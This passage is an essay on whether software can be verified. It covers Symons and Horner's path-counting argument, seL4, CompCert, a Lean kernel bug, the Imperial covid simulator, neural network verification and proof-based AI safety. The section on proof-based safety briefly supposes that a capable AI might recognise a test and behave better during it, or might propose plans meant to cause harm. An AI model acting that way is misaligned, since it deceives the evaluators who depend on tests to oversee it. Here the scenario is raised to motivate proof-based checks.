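In his 2014 comment, Angius argued that effective methods for characterizing software errors exist. He pointed to static analysers, which examine code without running it, and to model checking. Horner and Symons agreed that some static analysers use effective methods and that programmers should use them more. But they replied that static analysers, by definition, don't account for how branches depend on values that can be determined only by running the program.

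This is too strong. One form of static analysis, abstract interpretation, computes a range of possible values for each variable. In an example from Brain and Polgreen, if x is between 1 and 8 and y is between −4 and 4, then x + y is between −3 and 12. In the program with 100 branches, the range of x grows from 0–0 to 0–1, then to 0–2, and so on up to 0–100. The tool doesn't need the value of b, and nobody has to supply an invariant. A range can include values that never occur, which leads to false alarms, but engineers have used the technique to prove the absence of bugs in flight control software.

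Horner and Symons also agreed that some model checking is effective for models of software, but not for software itself. A model that leaves something out may be correct when the program is not. In the 2016 draft, Symons and Horner add that a model that leaves nothing out has at least as many paths as the program. Angius compares the gap between model and program to the question of whether a scientific model fits the observed world.

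Tool builders have narrowed this gap. Brain and Polgreen report that modern software model checkers typically build the description automatically from source code or a compiled form of it. One technique, bounded model checking, expresses all the paths in a single logical formula and uses a solver to look for a violation. The solver can still take a very long time, and if the program has loops, the result usually covers only a fixed number of passes through them. Still, engineers have used the technique on automotive software and at Amazon Web Services.

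Symons and Horner end the 2019 paper by saying that every approach they considered is tractable only for small systems, "nominally, containing fewer than 10 binary branches". Ten branches give only 1,024 paths, which a tester could cover in 17 minutes at one test a second. Their own limit in 2014 was 10^8 paths, or about 27 branches. The figure is also hard to reconcile with their report, in the same paper, that model checkers have verified hardware circuits with at least 10^50 states. A state is a snapshot of the values a system is storing, not a path through it, but a circuit needs at least 167 bits of storage to have 10^50 states, and no one could have examined them individually.

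### Who checks the checker?

In the 2016 draft, Symons and Horner raise a different problem, which is that anyone who uses a tool to verify a program has to know that the tool works. Checking the tool with itself would be circular, and checking it with a second tool raises the same question about the second. The chain of checks could end only with a checker small enough for people to test every branch, but they think this is unlikely, because a program that reads even a restricted programming language has around 10^45 paths. They add that no compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions) for any widely used standardized language is known to be error-free.

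The usual reply is that finding a proof is hard but checking one is comparatively simple. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains how proof assistants, programs that help people write formal proofs, rely on this difference. A small part called the kernel checks every step against the axioms and rules. The rest of the program can be large and buggy, because the kernel will reject any invalid proof it produces.

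The best-known program verified in this way is seL4, a kernel in the different sense of the core of an operating system. In *seL4*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues reported a proof that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C satisfy their specification. At one branch per ten lines, that much code has about 10^262 paths. According to Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, the proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, or 23 lines for every line of code.

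The seL4 project says that no one has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since the team finished the proof in 2009. Over the same period, people have found small defects in every class of unverified code in the system. According to the project's *What the Proofs Assume*, the proofs assume that about 340 lines of assembly code in the ARM version and some 1,200 lines of startup code are correct, and that the hardware behaves as described. The proof that secrets do not leak does not cover leaks through timing. The project also assumes that its logic is consistent and that the proof assistant, Isabelle, checked the proof correctly, although a separate small program can recheck it.

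CompCert, a C compiler, addresses the worry about compilers. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) describes the proof that if CompCert succeeds in translating a program, and the program does nothing that the C standard leaves undefined, the translated program has the same observable behaviour as the original. The proof does not cover the ordinary assembler and linker that process CompCert's output. The seL4 project quotes a result from researchers who spent six years of processor time trying to make compilers produce wrong code and found no such error in the 2011 development version of CompCert. They did find bugs in its unverified parts. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes how engineers now use CompCert in a control system for nuclear plants and avoid its unproved extensions.

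Small kernels can also be wrong. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about sequences of numbers, and the kernel of the proof assistant Lean accepted it. The disproof was invalid. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, by Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explains that it exploited a missing check in the kernel. A week-old version of nanoda, an independently written checker, also accepted the disproof, because of an unrelated bug, but an up-to-date version would have rejected it.

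By October, Lean came with a new kernel, con-leche, which has a machine-checked proof that it never accepts a contradiction. According to de Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), Lean's older kernel checked the proof, which assumes that a form of set theory is consistent. The compiler that turns con-leche into machine code could also have bugs, so the developers made a second version in another language, Rust. Symons and Horner are therefore right that the chain of checkers always ends in something people have to trust, but there are reasons to trust it besides exhaustive testing. People can read a small kernel, write independent versions and prove things about it, and each of these makes an undetected error less likely.

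### An older dispute about proofs and machines

Computer scientists have disagreed about the value of such proofs since the 1970s. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that proofs of programs would never play the role that proofs play in mathematics. They also thought verification would be hard to justify or manage because real programs change so often and have such complex specifications. The effort of verifying seL4 supports part of this, although machines now check proofs that no mathematicians would read.

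The philosopher James Fetzer made a more sweeping objection in 1988. He argued that a proof concerns an abstract program, whereas the program people use runs on a physical computer, so the proof can't guarantee what the computer will do. Lawrence Paulson, a computer scientist who works on proof assistants, replied in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (2025) that physicists also prove theorems about idealized models and use them successfully to predict real events. In his view, Fetzer's argument works only against someone who thinks verification makes testing unnecessary. The seL4 project still runs hundreds of tests for every change to the code, and it accepts that some assumptions about the physical world will always need support from outside the proof.

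A reassessment of the 1979 paper appeared on Ivan Gavran's website on 16 August 2026, according to Aktagon Signals, which publishes machine-written summaries. Its summary, *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, reports that AI tools have weakened the objection that automatic verification is out of reach. Writing down what a program should do is still difficult.

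## What do the arguments mean for software in use, from epidemic models to AI?

In March 2020, a simulation by Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London predicted that covid-19 could kill half a million people in the UK if the government did nothing to slow it. The country locked down soon afterwards. In *Software engineering standards for epidemiological models* (2020), Horner and Symons asked whether the program met the standards that engineers apply to aircraft and car control systems.

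From late March to late May, they read the public code, ran parts of it and applied analysis tools to it. They compared what they found with the requirements that a 2017 international standard for software development sets for software whose failure could kill many people. They did not assess the epidemiology.

The standard divides a project into six phases: specification, logical design, physical design, implementation, testing and maintenance. Horner and Symons found no public specification, design document, test plan or maintenance manual. The code had about 10,000 executable statements in some 30 files, and half of the code was in one file. About half of the code scored extremely high on McCabe's measure, mostly because of deeply nested if-then statements. Users had to enter 40 to 50 items of data, and the program did little to check that they were plausible. Horner and Symons acknowledge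 that documents may have existed privately and that the public code was not the exact version behind the March report.

Symons and Horner recommend that funders require safety-critical standards for any epidemic simulator that guides public policy, and that journals require access to the code and its documentation. Programs used only for research could follow looser rules. As evidence, they cite older studies in which software developed without a safety-critical process had at least ten times as many errors as software developed with one.

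That evidence comes from comparing error rates across projects, not from counting paths. By the 2014 formula, a program of 10,000 statements would have about 10^301 paths, too many to test under any development standard. The recommendation therefore depends on statistics about software errors, and in 2014 Symons and Horner doubted that anyone could rely on such statistics. It is also more useful than the 2014 conclusion, because a research team can act on it.

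### Reproducing the results

Stephen Eglen, a Cambridge researcher, co-founded Codecheck, whose reviewers rerun the code behind published research. He ran a reworked version of the simulator, and CODECHECK (2020) published his certificate on 29 May. According to the University of Cambridge, most of his figures were within 5% of those in the March report, and the trends were the same. He did not review the epidemiology.

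Horner and Symons rightly point out that such a check cannot show whether the program is correct, since a program with a wrong formula will reproduce its wrong answer. But the check is relevant to another complaint, that the code could give different results from identical starting values. Eglen's runs exactly matched Ferguson's own runs of the reworked version.

Rice, Wynne and colleagues (2020), four physicists in Edinburgh, also reproduced the predictions, in *Reproducing the long term predictions from Imperial College CovidSim Report 9*, and compared them with what happened next. They found that the program would have forecast the epidemic well if Ferguson's team had assumed a higher initial R0, the average number of people each case infects when nobody is immune. This suggests that the main problem was an input, not the code. It isn't conclusive, because adjusting an input until the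 output fits can also hide a coding error. Frigg and Reiss described this difficulty in 2009, noting that two mistakes can cancel out.

Software engineers called the coronavirus simulation's code "horrible" and "a buggy mess", according to Nature's *Critiqued coronavirus simulation gets thumbs up from code-checking efforts* (2020). Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford computer scientist, reviewed the complaints in Communications of the ACM. He thought the criticism of the team's engineering was perhaps justified, but said later analysis seemed to show that the program was not fundamentally flawed. He also said that most research software is written without professional rigour, to produce one set of results. Chue Hong and Hettrick (2020), in *Critique software, but understand the constraints it’s written under*, attribute this to universities judging researchers on their publications, which gives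 them little reason to spend time tidying and documenting code. They add that attacking researchers who release their code will discourage others from releasing theirs.

Ferguson's own defence was that better engineering would have delayed the report. He later estimated that locking down a week earlier might have saved 20,000 lives. Horner and Symons say that a detailed design document typically has ten pages for about every 50 statements of code. For this simulator, that comes to more than 2,000 pages, which gives an idea of the delay.

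Horner and Symons reply that urgency doesn't excuse the lack of a clear specification, from which the public could at least learn what the model assumes. Wooldridge suggests avoiding the choice between speed and quality by building and openly testing a national model before the next pandemic. The British Computer Society took a similar position to Horner and Symons, calling for professional standards wherever scientific code informs policy, although its director of policy told Times Higher Education that there was "no credible evidence" of major problems with the code.

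### What Symons and his co-authors say about AI

In a footnote to their 2014 paper, Symons and Horner mention two programs that had begun to do work people thought only human scientists could do. Eureqa, by Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson, inferred Newton's second law and the conservation of momentum from data on a double pendulum. The other predicted unknown side effects of approved drugs. Symons and Horner call such research "post-human science" and say that understanding it requires careful attention to its distinctive errors.

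They don't explain how path complexity affects such discoveries. In both examples, scientists can check the result without testing the program, by trying Eureqa's law on other pendulums or testing a predicted side effect in the laboratory. Testing the law is no harder if the program that produced it has 10^300 paths.

In *Can we trust Big Data?*, Symons and Alvarado (2016) applied the path argument to Big Data, the use of software to find patterns in large and varied collections of data. Their main example is Google Flu Trends, which was meant to predict flu outbreaks from people's Google searches. It missed the 2009 H1N1 pandemic and later overestimated flu by a large margin in 100 of 108 comparisons. Symons and Alvarado stress that researchers disagreed about the cause.

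But none of the explanations they report involves a fault on an untested path. Some researchers blamed an outbreak outside the usual flu season or differences between age groups and regions. Others blamed changes to Google's search engine, which altered what people searched for. Researchers also measured the errors by comparing the predictions with official flu figures, without examining any paths.

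Symons and Alvarado also consider Newman's objection that engineers can test a large program in parts. They answer that interactions between the parts create new untested paths, which is true when engineers haven't specified those interactions. They support this answer with weaker evidence, saying that after 70 years of climate modelling, scientists can claim an accuracy that averages "merely a day per decade". The figure comes from weather forecasting, where it means that forecasters can see about one day further ahead with each decade of work. This progress is evidence that people can measure and reduce the errors of a very large program made of many parts.

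### From paths to activation patterns

Symons and his co-authors did not apply the path argument to neural networks in these passages, so what follows is an inference from their work. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers fixed by training, called parameters, and adds up the results. In the common ReLU type, the unit passes on a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. A few dozen lines of code with hardly any branches can run a network of any size, so counting one branch per ten lines gives very few paths, even though the network's behaviour depends mostly on its parameters rather than the code.

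The path argument applies better to the units. Each unit is either on or off, like a two-way branch, so n units allow up to 2^n activation patterns. Researchers often test verification tools on ACAS Xu, a set of small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. Each network has 300 ReLU units, so it has up to 2^300 patterns, or about 10^90. By Symons and Horner's formula, a program would need 3,000 lines to have as many paths.

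As with paths, the true number can be much lower. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs and 50 units in its first layer. Each unit switches on at a flat boundary in the five-dimensional input space, and 50 such boundaries can divide that space into at most 2,369,936 regions. The first layer therefore has at most that many patterns, compared with 2^50, or about 10^15, if every combination of units were possible.

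ReLU units also differ from ordinary branches in that the output doesn't jump when they switch, because both arms give zero at the switching point. In a ReLU network, unlike most programs, a small enough change in the input therefore always produces a small change in the output. But the input change may need to be very small, since a change that people can't see may be enough to make a network misclassify an image.

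Verification tools can rule out many on/off patterns at once by calculating the range of values each unit can compute, much as abstract interpretation does for ordinary programs. Suppose an input x is between −1 and 1, and two units compute x + 2 and x − 3. The first result is between 1 and 3, so that unit is always on, and the second is between −4 and −2, so that unit is always off. This rules out three of the four possible patterns without running the network.

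A unit that computes x itself could be either on or off. Suppose the network outputs this unit's value minus x, and the specification requires that the output is never negative. The ranges only show that the output is between −1 and 2. The tool can then split the problem into two cases, a technique called branch and bound. If x is zero or more, the unit passes on x, and the output is x − x, or 0. If x is negative, the unit gives 0, and the output is −x, which is positive. The specification therefore holds for all of the infinitely many inputs in the range. Each split can still double the number of cases, but the tool only has to split units whose ranges don't show whether they are on or off.

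Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe the latest annual contest for these tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Eleven teams entered, and the organisers set 3,618 problems in 30 benchmarks. The previous year's contest had eight teams and 25 benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The networks in 2026 ranged from small test cases with about 100 parameters to an image classifier with 138 million, though most had fewer than ten million. The tools don't always solve the problems set for them in time. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, already had 175 billion parameters, more than 1,000 times as many as the largest network in the contest.

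A typical problem is to check whether a network is locally robust. The specification requires that the network's classification of one image stay the same as long as no pixel changes by more than a set limit. Other problems concern the safety of aircraft collision avoidance, the stability of a controller or the operation of a power system.

The contest also shows why a "verified" result calls for some caution. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, but the organisers generally don't know the right answer in advance. If tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply an input that demonstrates it. A tool that gives a false proof can therefore avoid the penalty if no other tool finds such an input. Many tools also model arithmetic as exact, whereas computers round numbers, so a result very close to the limit may depend on the machine.

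### Specifying safe behaviour

A faster verifier would not be enough to verify a general-purpose AI system. A local robustness specification refers only to a neural network's numerical inputs and outputs, but a rule like "Never help anyone build a weapon" refers to people's intentions, the meaning of words and events in the world. There is no agreed way to express these as conditions on a network's inputs and outputs.

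Developers can write a formal specification for part of the problem. For example, a tool could try to prove that a language model never outputs a particular list of instructions word for word. But the model could satisfy this specification and still give the same instructions in other words. Developers could instead train a second network to judge whether an answer is safe, and require that the first network's answers always pass. That specification is formal, but it relies on the second network, which can also be wrong.

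People also disagree about what counts as safe. Horner and Symons say that an epidemic simulator's specification should record how the people affected have settled conflicts of values, such as those between the interests of children and the elderly. They weren't writing about AI, but the point also applies to an AI system that millions of people use for different purposes.

### The case for and against proof-based safety

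Some researchers want to build AI safety on proofs despite these difficulties. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose a system with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that, if the world model is right, the AI meets the specification.

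This approach is most promising when nobody has to verify the AI itself. A large network could propose a plan for running a power grid, along with a proof that no line will carry more than its limit. A small checker would reject any plan without a valid proof, whether the network had made a mistake or was trying to cause harm. The proof covers every case within its assumptions, including cases an attacker picks. Testing can't offer the same protection, because a failure rate measured in tests holds only for similar conditions, and a capable AI might recognise a test and behave better during it.

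Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs are about symbols, so a guarantee about the physical world can be no better than the model behind it. He argues that nobody has a detailed enough model for many of the threats that worry people most. Nobody can calculate what a new virus would do to the human body or how a person will act on a chatbot's advice the way engineers can calculate the load on a power line. A checker that rejected everything without a proof would reject nearly everything people use a general-purpose assistant for, so companies would have a strong incentive not to use one.

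Supporters can answer that a cautious specification doesn't need a complete model of the world. It could, for instance, ban whole classes of chemicals without predicting what each would do. This works if the AI acts only through equipment whose behaviour engineers understand, such as a power grid or a chemical plant, but not if it is an assistant that talks to people about any subject, because its effects then depend on what those people do.

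### When AI writes the code and the proof

Verifying code that an AI has written is a different and much easier task than verifying the AI. The code is an ordinary program, and a proof about it is equally good whoever wrote it. But a proof that the software running a language model multiplies numbers correctly would not show that the model's answers are true or harmless.

AI systems have become much better at writing such proofs. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) asked language models to write programs from formal specifications, with machine-checked proofs that the programs satisfied the specifications. The benchmark has 12,504 specifications in three languages. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus, which adds proofs to the programming language Rust, and 27% in Lean. Dafny and Verus use an automatic solver for much of the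 proving, while Lean usually needs more explicit proofs. The sets of problems also differ, so the differences in success rates aren't due to the languages alone.

In an older Dafny test, the program already exists and the model has to add the hints the solver needs, including loop invariants. The best success rate rose from 68% to 96% in about a year. Finding an invariant often takes the kind of inspiration that D2 rules out. In practice, AI makes D2 and D3, the requirement that a machine can do the work, much less of an obstacle. It could also greatly reduce the work of verification, which took 20 person-years for seL4.

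Their other demands are harder to meet. A model that succeeds on 96% of tasks is not an effective method, because it can fail on the next one. D1 requires that the resources needed grow slowly with the size of the program, and nothing guarantees this. D5 requires the method always to finish, and Turing's proof still shows that no method can do so for every program. But an engineer with one program to verify doesn't need a method that works for all programs. If the model fails, the engineer can try again or rewrite the program, and the proof checker will reject invalid proofs unless the checker itself has a bug.

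Proofs are still rare in everyday programming. In *Sound Static Program Analysis in Modern Software Engineering*, Ferrara, Hadarean and colleagues (2025) reported that many companies rely on shallow checks that miss serious flaws, and that machine-written code brings new difficulties. Their report followed a seminar of 36 researchers in October 2025. They favour a kind of analysis that can prove a program is free of certain common errors, such as dividing by zero. Almost every program should avoid these errors, so nobody has to write a separate specification for each program.

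Vibecheck, the tool that came second in the 2026 neural network contest, is largely the work of an AI. According to Ladner and colleagues, a team at Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Its ranking is good evidence that it works on problems like those in the contest, but this evidence comes from testing and doesn't prove that its code is correct.

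A proof would also be only as good as its specification. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets it, and a proof checker would accept a proof of that. The specification must also require that the output contain the same items as the input. Even an AI that could prove anything provable would have had no public specification for Imperial's simulator to work from. With one, it might have proved that the code computed the model correctly, but not that the team had assumed the right R0.
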